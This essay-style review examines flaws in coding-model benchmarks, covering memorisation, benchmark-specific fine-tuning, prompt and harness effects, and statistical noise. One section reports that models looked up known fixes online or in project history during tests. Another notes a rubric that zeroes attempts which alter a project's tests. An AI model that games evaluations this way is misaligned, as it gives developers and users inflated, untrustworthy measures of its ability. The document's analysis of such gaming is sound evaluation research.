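A model that relies on memory should do worse when the task changes. EvoEval, a 2024 benchmark, used a language model to turn HumanEval problems into new ones, and *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) took a similar approach. The main weakness of this approach is that the new problems may also be harder.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this by keeping each SWE-bench Verified bug and changing the code around it. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. With all these changes, GPT-5.1's score fell from 44.6% to 36.2%, GPT-5.4 mini's from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell the most, by 14.4 points,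 but they tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination.

Most of the drop came from the new names. Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points and left the other two unchanged. But names also carry meaning. A programmer who had never used Django could guess that a `QuerySet` has something to do with database queries, but `LedgerSuite` gives no such hint. Part of the drop may therefore come from less informative names, rather than from models being unable to use what they had memorized.

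To test whether the changes made tasks harder, Chen, Yang and colleagues applied them to 110 issues created after GPT-5.4 mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks (17.3%) both with and without the changes. The researchers conclude that the changes do not make tasks harder, but 110 tasks are too few to be sure. GPT-5.4 mini lost about a quarter of its score on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss on the new issues would be only four or five tasks, which could easily go unnoticed.

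The number of actions the model took is better evidence. The changes made GPT-5.4 mini take 76% more actions per task on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% more on the new issues. Most of the additional actions on SWE-bench Verified went into searching and reading code, so the model had probably been relying partly on memory to locate code. Knowing where things are in Django is different from knowing the fix to a particular bug. That knowledge would help someone who develops Django, but not a company whose private code no model has seen.

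### Looking up the answer during the test

Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because of copied solutions and has not brought it back. Version 2.1 of the index averages three other benchmarks, according to the *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

Cursor, which makes coding tools, measured how much such copying raises scores. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* compares results from a standard harness with results from a stricter one that blocked the open web and the projects' later history. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point.

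The stricter harness also reversed a ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual. Composer 2.5 had led Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3%, but without outside access, Opus 4.6 led by 76.1% to 71.6%.

Cursor also had a model review Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, and concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. If Opus 4.8 could not have solved any of those tasks without the fix, it would have scored about 32% in the stricter harness. It scored 73.0%, so it could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks by itself, assuming its other results stayed the same. The share of copied answers is therefore a poor measure of how much copying raised the score.

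The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Jain notes that models looked for known fixes more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping, and that SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later project history from the computing environments they supply. The stricter harness may also have blocked legitimate research, such as reading a library's documentation. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, so it has an interest in finding fault with public ones, but the result is more believable because Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

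### What the remedies cost

Testing models on new tasks is the most obvious remedy, but newer tasks also differ in difficulty from older ones. SWE-rebench now runs a leaderboard that groups tasks by month. On the 48 tasks in its January 2026 update, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% and GLM-5, an open Chinese model, scored 42.1%, according to AI-Radar. On the 57 tasks from February, the same models scored 65.3% and 62.8%, according to SWE-rebench (2026).

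The two models' scores rose by 14 and 21 points in a month after SWE-rebench lifted a limit of 80 steps and started giving models the names of functions that some tests call. The February tasks may also have been easier. The models themselves had not improved by that much, so a model's score for one month is not comparable with another model's score for a different month.

Monthly sets are also small. Opus 4.6 ranked first in February, but with 57 tasks its score has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way, and the tenth-ranked model was 5.3 points behind. The leaderboard's error of 0.66 points for Opus 4.6 covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks.

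Collecting tasks quickly also leaves less time to check them. The original SWE-rebench used a language model to predict whether a task's tests were fair, and the model's predictions matched human labels in 67% of cases. Once tasks are public, companies can train their next models on them, so SWE-rebench marks the results of any model released after a task was created.

Private tasks stay unseen for longer. OpenAI recommends having experts write them and keeping them unpublished, though it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. For benchmarks that must be public, it suggests password protection and canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that let developers find a benchmark and filter it out of their training data. The strings work only if developers filter for them and copies of the benchmark keep them.

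The main drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't check them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and disclosed nothing about how it chose or checked the tasks. Cursor (2026) publishes scores for several companies' models on its private benchmark, but readers still can't inspect the tasks. Researchers found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because the tasks were public, whereas similar faults in Expert-SWE could go unnoticed outside OpenAI.

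Independent evaluators also find it hard to keep their tasks private. To test a model that runs only on its maker's servers, they have to send the tasks there and rely on the company not to train on them.

Developers have also started to screen benchmarks for tasks that their models may have memorised. Anthropic writes in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI notes next to the SWE-Bench Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Ganhotra, who quotes both, objects that the companies still publish the scores, and wants every leaderboard to add a second score for any cleaner subset of tasks.

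A second score would help, but its accuracy depends on the screen. A strict screen may flag tasks that a model hasn't memorised but whose fixes are easy to guess, and removing those makes the model look worse than it is. A lenient one leaves memorised tasks in. In the earlier example, a model passed 60% of unseen tasks but scored 67% because it had memorised a fifth of the benchmark. If a screen finds and removes half of the memorised tasks, they still make up a ninth of what remains, and the model scores 64%. That matches the uncontaminated model's score, even though the uncontaminated model does four points better on new tasks.

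## Training aimed at one benchmark

A model can score higher on a benchmark without having seen any of its tasks, if developers train it on similar ones. Many research groups do this for SWE-bench. They usually have a strong model fix bugs from other projects inside a harness and keep the records of its successful attempts, called trajectories. They then fine-tune a smaller model, training it further to imitate those trajectories. Some groups instead use reinforcement learning, in which the smaller model makes its own attempts and training makes the actions that led to passing tests more likely. Both methods produce a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that has been trained further for a particular task.

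### What the extra training teaches

Training aimed at one benchmark may make a checkpoint better at programming, but it certainly gives the checkpoint practice with one way of working, including which commands the harness offers, how to write edits the harness accepts, and when to stop.

Shibaev and colleagues ran a small experiment that helps to separate coding skill from skill at using a harness. They removed methods (functions that belong to a class) from Django's code and asked models to write them again. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, got 64.1% right when the prompt contained the rest of the file. It got 8.6% in the SWE-agent harness, where it had ten steps to open the file and add the method. SWE-agent-LM-32B, the same model after training on issue resolution, got 66.6% with the file in the prompt and 39.6% in the harness. Training added 2.5 points outside the harness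 and 31 points in it, so the model mostly gained skill at working through the harness.

That skill is useful because most people who use coding agents run them in a harness. SWE-agent-LM-32B needs enough steps to show it, and with 75 steps it reached 63.5%, close to its score without a harness. The original model might also have improved with more steps, but Shibaev and colleagues did not have the budget to test this.

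Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar effect in mathematics. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model with several versions that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned versions initially led by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained every model on the benchmark's own questions, using one correct answer and otherwise rewarding answers that matched the model's own most common answer. The lead almost disappeared, though a version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, stayed ahead. The effect could be larger or smaller for code.

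### Seven checkpoints on Django tasks

In their main experiment, Shibaev and colleagues tested whether training for SWE-bench helps with other work on the same code. They chose Django because of its large share of SWE-bench Verified, and built three benchmarks from version 4.0.4, each with 359 test tasks:

- In method generation, the model gets a file with one method's body missing and a description of what the method does, and writes the method.
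- In method completion, it gets the file up to the middle of a method and writes the rest. The median method has four lines, so the missing part is often only about two lines.
- In program repair, it gets a file with one broken method and the output of the failing tests, and returns a corrected method. Most of the broken methods are failed attempts by other Qwen models.

Django's own tests grade the answers. The models also attempted 341 LiveCodeBench problems published after 1 October 2024. Every model answered in a single reply, without a harness.

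The table gives the change in points from the original model to the checkpoint. The SWE-bench Verified scores come from the checkpoints' own papers.

| Checkpoint | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Qwen2.5-Coder-32B* | | | | | |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
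| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| *From Qwen2.5-Coder-7B* | | | | | |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| *From Qwen3-32B* | | | | | |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

All seven checkpoints improved on SWE-bench, by 13 to 33 points, but on the other four benchmarks their scores rose in 10 cases and fell in 18. Shibaev and colleagues describe this as "no cross-task transfer". They also write that five of the seven checkpoints got worse on most of the other benchmarks, but their table shows four. The two R2EGym checkpoints each improved on two and got worse on two.

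### How much the losses prove

The count of gains and losses is weak evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, 28 independent comparisons would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 10 about 18% of the time. These comparisons also aren't independent, because four of the checkpoints come from the same original model. If that model happened to do unusually well on the repair tasks, all four would appear to have got worse.

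Each score comes from one run. With 359 tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between two models' results, a difference of less than about 5 points could be chance. Ten of the 28 changes are larger than that, and all ten are losses. But six of the ten belong to OpenHands LM and SWE-agent-LM-7B, which sometimes failed to answer in the required format. On 113 method-generation tasks that SWE-agent-LM-7B had solved before its training, its new answers did not run, mainly because it wrapped its code in tags, as it would in an agent's harness. A more forgiving grading program might have marked some of these answers correct.

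Without those two checkpoints, there are 9 gains and 11 losses, and the average change is a loss of 1.2 points. The same five checkpoints gained an average of 25.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. This is fairly clear evidence that the training brought no comparable improvement on these single-reply tasks, but much weaker evidence that it made the models worse programmers.

Shibaev and colleagues traced only 47.2% of the newly failed Django answers to formatting or parsing. The rest had other errors, such as code that ran but failed a test. Six of the seven checkpoints gained slightly on method generation, but six lost on completion and six on repair. The losses on repair are surprising because fixing a bug from test output seems the closest of the three tasks to issue resolution. One possible reason is that an agent in a harness can try a fix, run the tests and try again, whereas here the model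 had only one reply.

"No transfer" is also too strong because the table compares issue resolution in a harness with other tasks outside one, so the task and the set-up change together. When both SWE-agent checkpoints did method generation in the harness they had trained with, they beat their original models by 25 and 31 points. Training for issue resolution did carry over to another task when the harness stayed the same.

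### Training on one Django task

Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned the two Qwen2.5-Coder models on each Django task separately, using 3,180 training examples. They kept related classes together in either the training or the test set, so that a model couldn't learn a method in the test set from closely related ones in the training set. The table again shows changes in points, with the trained task in bold.

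| Model | Trained on | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | Generation | **+7.0** | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| 32B | Completion | +2.0 | **+14.5** | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| 32B | Repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | **+8.9** | −2.6 |
| 7B | Generation | **+5.3** | −0.8 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| 7B | Completion | −33.2 | **+13.1** | −16.4 | −0.3 |
| 7B | Repair | +2.8 | +0.3 | **+23.1** | −0.3 |

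Each of the six models improved on the task it was trained on, but scores fell in 13 of the 18 other comparisons. No model had the advantage of a familiar harness, and all three tasks used the same codebase, so these results are clearer evidence of specialisation than those in the first table. The largest losses came from training on completion, which teaches a model to continue a method from the middle. The other Django tasks require the model to write the whole method, and the study attributes the 7B model's low scores to overfitting to the output format.

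Training on repair raised method generation scores by 5.0 and 2.8 points, but training on generation lowered repair scores by 4.5 and 2.0 points. This may be because a repair task requires a model to work out what a method should do and then write all of it, although changes this small could be due to chance.

The experiment used one standard training recipe, with no attempt to find the best settings. It shows what a team could easily produce by training and testing on only one template. A team that wanted a general coding model would train on a mix of tasks.

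### Training that carries over

Two groups at Carnegie Mellon University tested such mixtures. Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, had agents build software projects from scratch, then trained models on a mixture of adding features, fixing bugs, writing tests and building libraries. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Gym*, used simpler exercises, none of which required fixing a reported issue, such as finding a function from a description and adding a comment to it, or marking every function that another one calls.

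Xie and colleagues report results for both mixtures and for three training sets that contain only issue-resolution data. All the models in the table started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In SWT-Bench, a model must write a test that reproduces a reported bug, and in Commit-0 it must write a whole library.

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench Verified | Commit-0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
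| SWE-Gym, issues only | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| R2E-Gym, issues only | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith, issues only | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues' mixture | 31.2% | 16.2% | 14.0% |
| Xie and colleagues' exercises | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |
| Both mixtures | 33.6% | 21.0% | 15.5% |

The R2E-Gym and SWE-smith models are the 32B R2EGym and SWE-agent checkpoints from the Django study. Training on issues alone raised the score for building libraries in all three cases but lowered the score for writing tests in two. The mixtures improved all three scores. Someone choosing by SWE-bench Verified alone would have picked the SWE-smith model, which does worse than either mixture on the other two benchmarks.

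More varied training data also improved issue resolution itself. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7B model on 213 issue-resolution trajectories, and it solved 11.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Adding 280 trajectories of general project work made no difference. Adding another 211 trajectories of writing tests and building libraries raised the score to 17.0%. More data alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since the first addition was larger and had no effect.

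A model trained on Xie and colleagues' exercises gained 25 points on SWE-bench Verified without ever having practised fixing issues, which is good evidence of transfer. The result also suggests that much of the 33-point gain from SWE-smith could come from learning to search a codebase and edit files reliably, which has little to do with fixing bugs as such. In follow-up tests on 50 easy SWE-bench tasks, the benefit collapsed when Xie and colleagues removed the file-editing steps from the training examples. LiveCodeBench problems were poor training material even when placed inside a dummy codebase. Practising on SWE-bench's own twelve projects gave no advantage over practising on others.

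The strongest recent evidence of transfer comes from a much larger model. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code with reinforcement learning on 1,000 repository-level tasks and 700 command-line tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, but it fell to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. Scores rose on all six benchmarks they tried, including SWE-Bench Pro (60.1% to 64.8%), DeepSWE (31.0% to 43.4%) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (67.4% to 82.0%). On SWE-Marathon, which asks for complete systems that take hours to build, the model solved five of 20 tasks, up from one.

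The model improved least on SWE-Bench Pro, which has the same format as its training tasks. If it had merely learned that format, its score there should have risen the most, or close to it. Mehta and colleagues read the model's attempts and found that the original version often built nearly all of a feature but missed a requirement. On one task with 20 requirements, it put two functions in the wrong place and passed 121 of 137 tests, while the trained version passed all 137. A habit of checking the whole specification would help on most coding tasks.

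Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so they have an interest in the result. They ran each benchmark once, and four of the six used a harness much like the one in training. The other two, which used unfamiliar harnesses, were SWE-Marathon, where the trained model solved four more tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, where another company measured the baseline. The overall gain is still too large and consistent to be due to chance. But all six benchmarks involve an agent working over many steps, so the study doesn't contradict the Django results for single replies.

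Two other papers do report gains on single-reply tasks. *daVinci-Env* (2026) describes a 32B model whose HumanEval score rose from 61.4% to 90.5% after training on software-engineering tasks. Some of that gain probably came from familiarity with the format, since 61% is low for a model of that size. *SWE-RL* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on real code changes improved a model's function writing, library use and even mathematics, while a version fine-tuned on examples got worse on average.

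Reinforcement learning may therefore carry over better than imitation. According to Mehta and colleagues, DeepSWE-Preview, the only checkpoint in the Django study with more gains than losses, was also trained with reinforcement learning. But it started from a newer model than the other six did. The two Carnegie Mellon groups also got broad gains from imitation, so the choice of tasks matters too.

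Even very broad training involves trade-offs. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) compares its coding model with Qwen3-Next, a general model built on the same base. On eleven coding benchmarks that don't use an agent harness, the coding model is ahead on six and behind on five. It leads by 13.3 points on Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several languages, and its largest loss is 3.1 points, on a database query benchmark. These losses are far smaller than the worst in the Django study.

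### When the harness changes

Fine-tuning can also specialise a model to one harness, so that it does worse in others on the same tasks. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four fine-tuned models on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B solved 52.6% of the tasks in OpenHands, where it had trained, but only 8.4% in OpenCode, which could not parse its command format. The original Qwen3-32B solved 18.4% in OpenCode, so the fine-tuning made the model worse in that harness.

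Outside OpenHands, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions in 11 of 12 combinations of model and harness, though often by less than in OpenHands. One model gained 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness.

Developers can reduce this dependence by varying the training format. The Qwen team found that training on more ways of writing commands raised the score on SWE-bench Verified with the same amount of data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits varied formats for the model's steady results across harnesses. But one of the models that Thangarajah and colleagues tested had been trained on many formats and still fell from 50.5% in OpenHands to 15.6% in mini-swe-agent.

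### What researchers should report

Shibaev and colleagues want researchers who propose a training method to say which abilities carry over to other tasks. They think a single benchmark is fine for quick checks during development, but that research on smaller models needs several kinds of task. For leading models, they suggest open-ended trials, such as hackathons in which teams work with randomly assigned AI assistants. They say a company that fine-tunes a model on its own code should have its developers try it. They also ask for grants and conference tracks that reward people for maintaining benchmarks, and for an agreed list of coding abilities to test.

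Jordan and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous benchmarking can cost too much and that researchers should run controlled experiments to learn how a method works. Shibaev and colleagues reply that both are necessary, because only benchmarks show how useful a method is outside the experiment. Their own study gives Jordan and colleagues' argument some support, because comparing SWE-agent-LM-32B with and without a harness explains more about its 33-point gain than its scores on the other benchmarks do.

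Another objection is that researchers already replace flawed benchmarks. They built SWE-bench because HumanEval's tasks were narrow, and LiveCodeBench because of worries about contamination. Shibaev and colleagues answer that replacement takes too long, since concerns about SWE-bench's tests and leaked answers appeared in 2024 and it is still the most popular benchmark of its kind. OpenAI's two audits show that some correction is happening, but they examined tasks and models' answers to them. That method can't detect specialisation, because a specialised model's answers may be good, and its specialisation appears only when it is tested on a different kind of work.

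## Results from one model, one harness or one run

A prompt or training method can pass many different tests on one model and still fail on another. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. If adding examples to a prompt raises one model's score by 8 points and lowers another's by 8, the average effect is zero, even though both scores changed.

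### Prompting techniques on older and newer models

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested for this with three pairs of models, each with an older and a newer member. The tasks were 218 Python functions from real projects. Every model received each task with five different prompts:

- Zero-shot gives only the description of the function.
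- Few-shot adds two examples of an input and the correct output.
- Chain-of-thought tells the model to think carefully and explain its answer step by step.
- Contrastive chain-of-thought adds correct examples and two wrong explanations, made by shuffling the names and numbers in a correct one.
- Program-of-thought, in an adapted form, asks for step-by-step thinking with every step written as code.

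Three runs produced 19,620 answers. Rudyk and colleagues dropped 23 tasks because each had at least one answer with no usable code, which left 195 tasks and 17,550 answers. The paper gives changes as percentages of the zero-shot score, which the table converts into numbers of tasks, averaged over the three runs. Two of the 195 tasks are about one percentage point.

| Model | Solved with zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Contrastive | Program-of-thought |
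|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

Rudyk and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that newer GPT models gain little from structured prompts, or even lose, while Qwen models continue to benefit substantially. GPT-4o gained much less from examples than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it gained 7.7 tasks from contrastive prompts, which is more than GPT-3.5 Turbo gained from them and more than Qwen2.5 gained from any kind of prompt. Qwen2 lost tasks with both kinds of examples, so the benefit began with Qwen2.5 rather than continuing from the earlier model.

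Results depended more consistently on what the prompt contained than on which company made the model. The two prompts with examples helped every model except Qwen2. The two that only told the model how to reason helped Mistral 7B and hardly any other model. Any model may need facts that the description leaves out, such as the output format, and examples can supply them, while an instruction to think step by step does not.

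Chain-of-thought shows the clearest reversal, from a gain of 6.7 tasks for Mistral 7B to a loss of 3.0 for Mistral Large. Mistral Large is also about 17 times the size of Mistral 7B, so the reversal may have little to do with one model being newer, as the paper acknowledges.

These effects are all small, and the paper reports no significance tests. With contrastive prompts, Mistral 7B solved 67, 72 and 77 tasks in its three runs, a range as wide as the largest effect in the table. The pattern across six models deserves some trust, but the table's individual results are not reliable on their own.

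The study partly repeats an earlier one, *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2024), which tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a prompt on 221 tasks and three models. Telling the model the function's signature (its name and parameters) helped all three. Examples helped GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B but had no significant effect on Mistral Small. Chain-of-thought, a list of available packages, and a persona ("a software developer who follows best coding practices") had no significant effect on correctness in any model. GPT-4o scored 47.1% with the worst combination and 57.5% with the best.

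Khojah and colleagues describe their results as consistent across models, while Rudyk and colleagues stress the differences. Their findings conflict less than they seem to, because the most effective addition in the first study was the signature, which the second study left out. Without a signature, models often get the number or order of the parameters wrong, and the tests then fail even if the rest of the code is good. No model can reliably guess this information, so it makes sense that supplying it helped all of them.

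Both studies tested GPT-4o, and three of the prompts had the same wording in each. On the same 195 tasks, it scored 47.7% with zero-shot prompts in the first study and 42.3% in the second. With examples, it scored 51.6% and 43.6%, so the gain from examples shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3. Across the three shared prompts, GPT-4o scored 6.5 points lower on average in the second study, a larger change than any prompt made to any model's score in the table.

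Rudyk and colleagues offer no convincing reason for this gap. They accessed GPT-4o through an intermediary service, whereas Khojah and colleagues used OpenAI's own service. Both identify the model only as GPT-4o, a name that has covered several versions.

### The language of the prompt

Sign reversals are much larger in a study that varied the human language of the task. In 2024, a group in Japan found that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, did best on programming contest problems when they were written in Japanese. Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, repeated the experiment with seven models and five runs each. The table shows results on 756 problems from the Japanese contest site AtCoder, averaged over four levels of difficulty.

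| Model | English | Japanese | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.5% | 82.4% | +7.9 |
| GitHub Copilot | 24.2% | 29.5% | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.5% | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 76.3% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 2.8% | 0.5% | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4% | 23.7% | −7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 52.9% | 37.6% | −15.3 |

The Copilot result was real, but a developer who applied it to Qwen2.5-Coder 14B would lose 15 points. The average effect over the seven models is −1.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 8. If these models were a random sample of all models, the 95% prediction interval for an eighth would run from roughly −22 to +19 points. That range is too wide to predict whether the eighth model would gain or lose, so it would need to be tested.

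The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 32 hard LeetCode problems, o3-mini scored 84.4% in English and 62.5% in Japanese, whereas on AtCoder it scored higher in Japanese. AtCoder publishes its problems in Japanese and English, while LeetCode uses English and Chinese, so Tokumasu and colleagues had to translate the LeetCode problems into Japanese. Models generally did better in a site's official languages, possibly because their training data included the original wording.

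Most of these models are old. Rudyk and colleagues tested none newer than 2024. They cite work by Wang and colleagues in which o1-mini, an early reasoning model, often did as well or better with a plain instruction than with an elaborate prompt. Today's leading models usually reason before they answer, so telling them to think step by step probably matters even less. Tokumasu and colleagues ran the newest model in the language study, DeepSeek-V3.2, between February and April 2026. On AtCoder, the language of the problems made almost no difference to its results, but on LeetCode it lost 14 to 19 points when the problems were in Japanese, so sensitivity to the prompt has not disappeared.

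### The same model in different harnesses

When a model works as an agent, much of the prompt comes from the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) measured the harness's effect on three 2026 models with downloadable weights. Each model attempted the 642 tasks in a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro once in each of three harnesses. Mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't have this time limit.

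| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.3 in two harnesses and trails it by only 0.6 points in Pi. Inkling comes last in every harness, but its gap to GLM-5.3 ranges from 4.8 points in OpenCode to 12.5 in Pi.

Dan and colleagues conclude that the harness barely affects the accuracy of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. They calculate that it accounts for 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeds, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. These low figures arise partly because the benchmark is easy for such models, and a score of 96% leaves little room for change. However, moving from Pi to OpenCode cut failures by more than 40% for Inkling (from 102 to 54) and Kimi K3 (from 26 to 15), while GLM-5.3's went from 22 to 23. The effect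 of the harness therefore seems to depend on the model, although the Kimi K3 figures rest on few tasks.

Token use varied more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses. GLM-5.3 therefore used nearly three times as many tokens per solved task as Kimi K3 in Pi, but only about 1.4 times as many in mini-swe-agent.

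Some harness effects are accidents. Pi and OpenCode made agents use a different version of Node, which runs JavaScript, than the grading program used. In 13 attempts, an agent rebuilt a component with the wrong version, the grading program crashed, and the attempt counted as a failure.

With specialised models, the harness can even reverse a ranking, so a single experiment can badly underrate a model. When Shibaev and colleagues had models write missing Django methods without a harness, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 52.9% and its checkpoint specialised for SWE-agent scored 5.9%. In the SWE-agent harness, the checkpoint scored 24.5% and the original model scored 0.0%.

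No harness is neutral, so evaluators can't make a comparison fair just by choosing the right one. DeepSWE gives every model the same single command-line tool, which may put a model at a disadvantage if its maker trained it with other tools. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, instead give each model the kind of tools its maker provides. This is closer to how people use the models, but they acknowledge that part of a gap between two models could come from the tools. Dan and colleagues attribute each score to a combination of model, harness and reasoning effort, which is the strongest claim a single set-up can support.

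### Why two equal gaps can mean different things

A model's results also vary between runs when evaluators keep the set-up the same. Evaluators sometimes try to prevent this by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token, to zero. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, warn that this does not guarantee identical results. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change one token, after which the rest of the answer diverges. Companies also sometimes change the systems behind their models without notice.

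The best way to judge whether a gap is more than chance is to compare the results task by task. Two comparisons from the harness experiment show why. Kimi K3 solved 11 more tasks in OpenCode than in Pi. Inkling solved 11 more in OpenCode than in mini-swe-agent. Both gaps are 1.7 points on the same 642 tasks, but the results behind them differ:

| Comparison | Solved only in OpenCode | Solved only in the other harness | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
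|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, OpenCode and Pi | 17 | 6 | 3% |
| Inkling, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent | 34 | 23 | 18% |

If two harnesses were equally good, each task solved in only one of them would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 6 would happen only about 3% of the time in 23 tosses, but 34 to 23 is ordinary for 57. The harnesses' total scores can't distinguish these cases, because both splits produce a difference of 11 tasks. Even the 3% result needs some caution, since Dan and colleagues made nine such comparisons and one result like this among nine is not remarkable.

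The same test shows that the prompting study can establish little. Its largest average gain was about ten tasks out of 195. In a single run, a net gain of ten would be significant only if no more than about 20 tasks had switched between passing and failing. Rudyk and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check how many did.

### ExpertCrowd-SWE and a lead of 3.6 points

ExpertCrowd-SWE, published in November 2026, is useful for studying how chance affects scores because its evaluators ran every task more than once and reported several kinds of uncertainty. Its 100 tasks come from 87 open-source projects in 11 programming languages. Seventeen engineers from the network of Toptal, a company that matches clients with freelance experts, wrote the tasks. Each task is a request for a change that nobody has published. The median request has 148 words, and the median reference solution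 changes 471 lines. Toptal keeps 76 of the tasks private.

Grading gives partial credit. Each task has a list of criteria, with a median of ten, whose weights add up to 1. An attempt normally scores the total weight of the criteria it meets. If an attempt fails an essential criterion, its score can't exceed a cap such as 0.60. If it breaks an absolute condition, for example by altering the project's own tests, it scores zero. On one task about cancelling jobs in a queue, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6%.

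Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each of 100 tasks. Each score has two margins of error. The wider one accounts for the choice of tasks, and the narrower one accounts only for variation between runs on these tasks. The last two columns show the number of tasks on which a model earned full credit.

| Model | Score | Margin for choice of tasks | Margin for reruns | Full credit at least once | Full credit all five times |
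|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | ±4.7 | ±1.9 | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | ±5.5 | ±1.5 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | ±3.7 | ±0.4 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | ±4.3 | ±1.5 | 9 | 1 |
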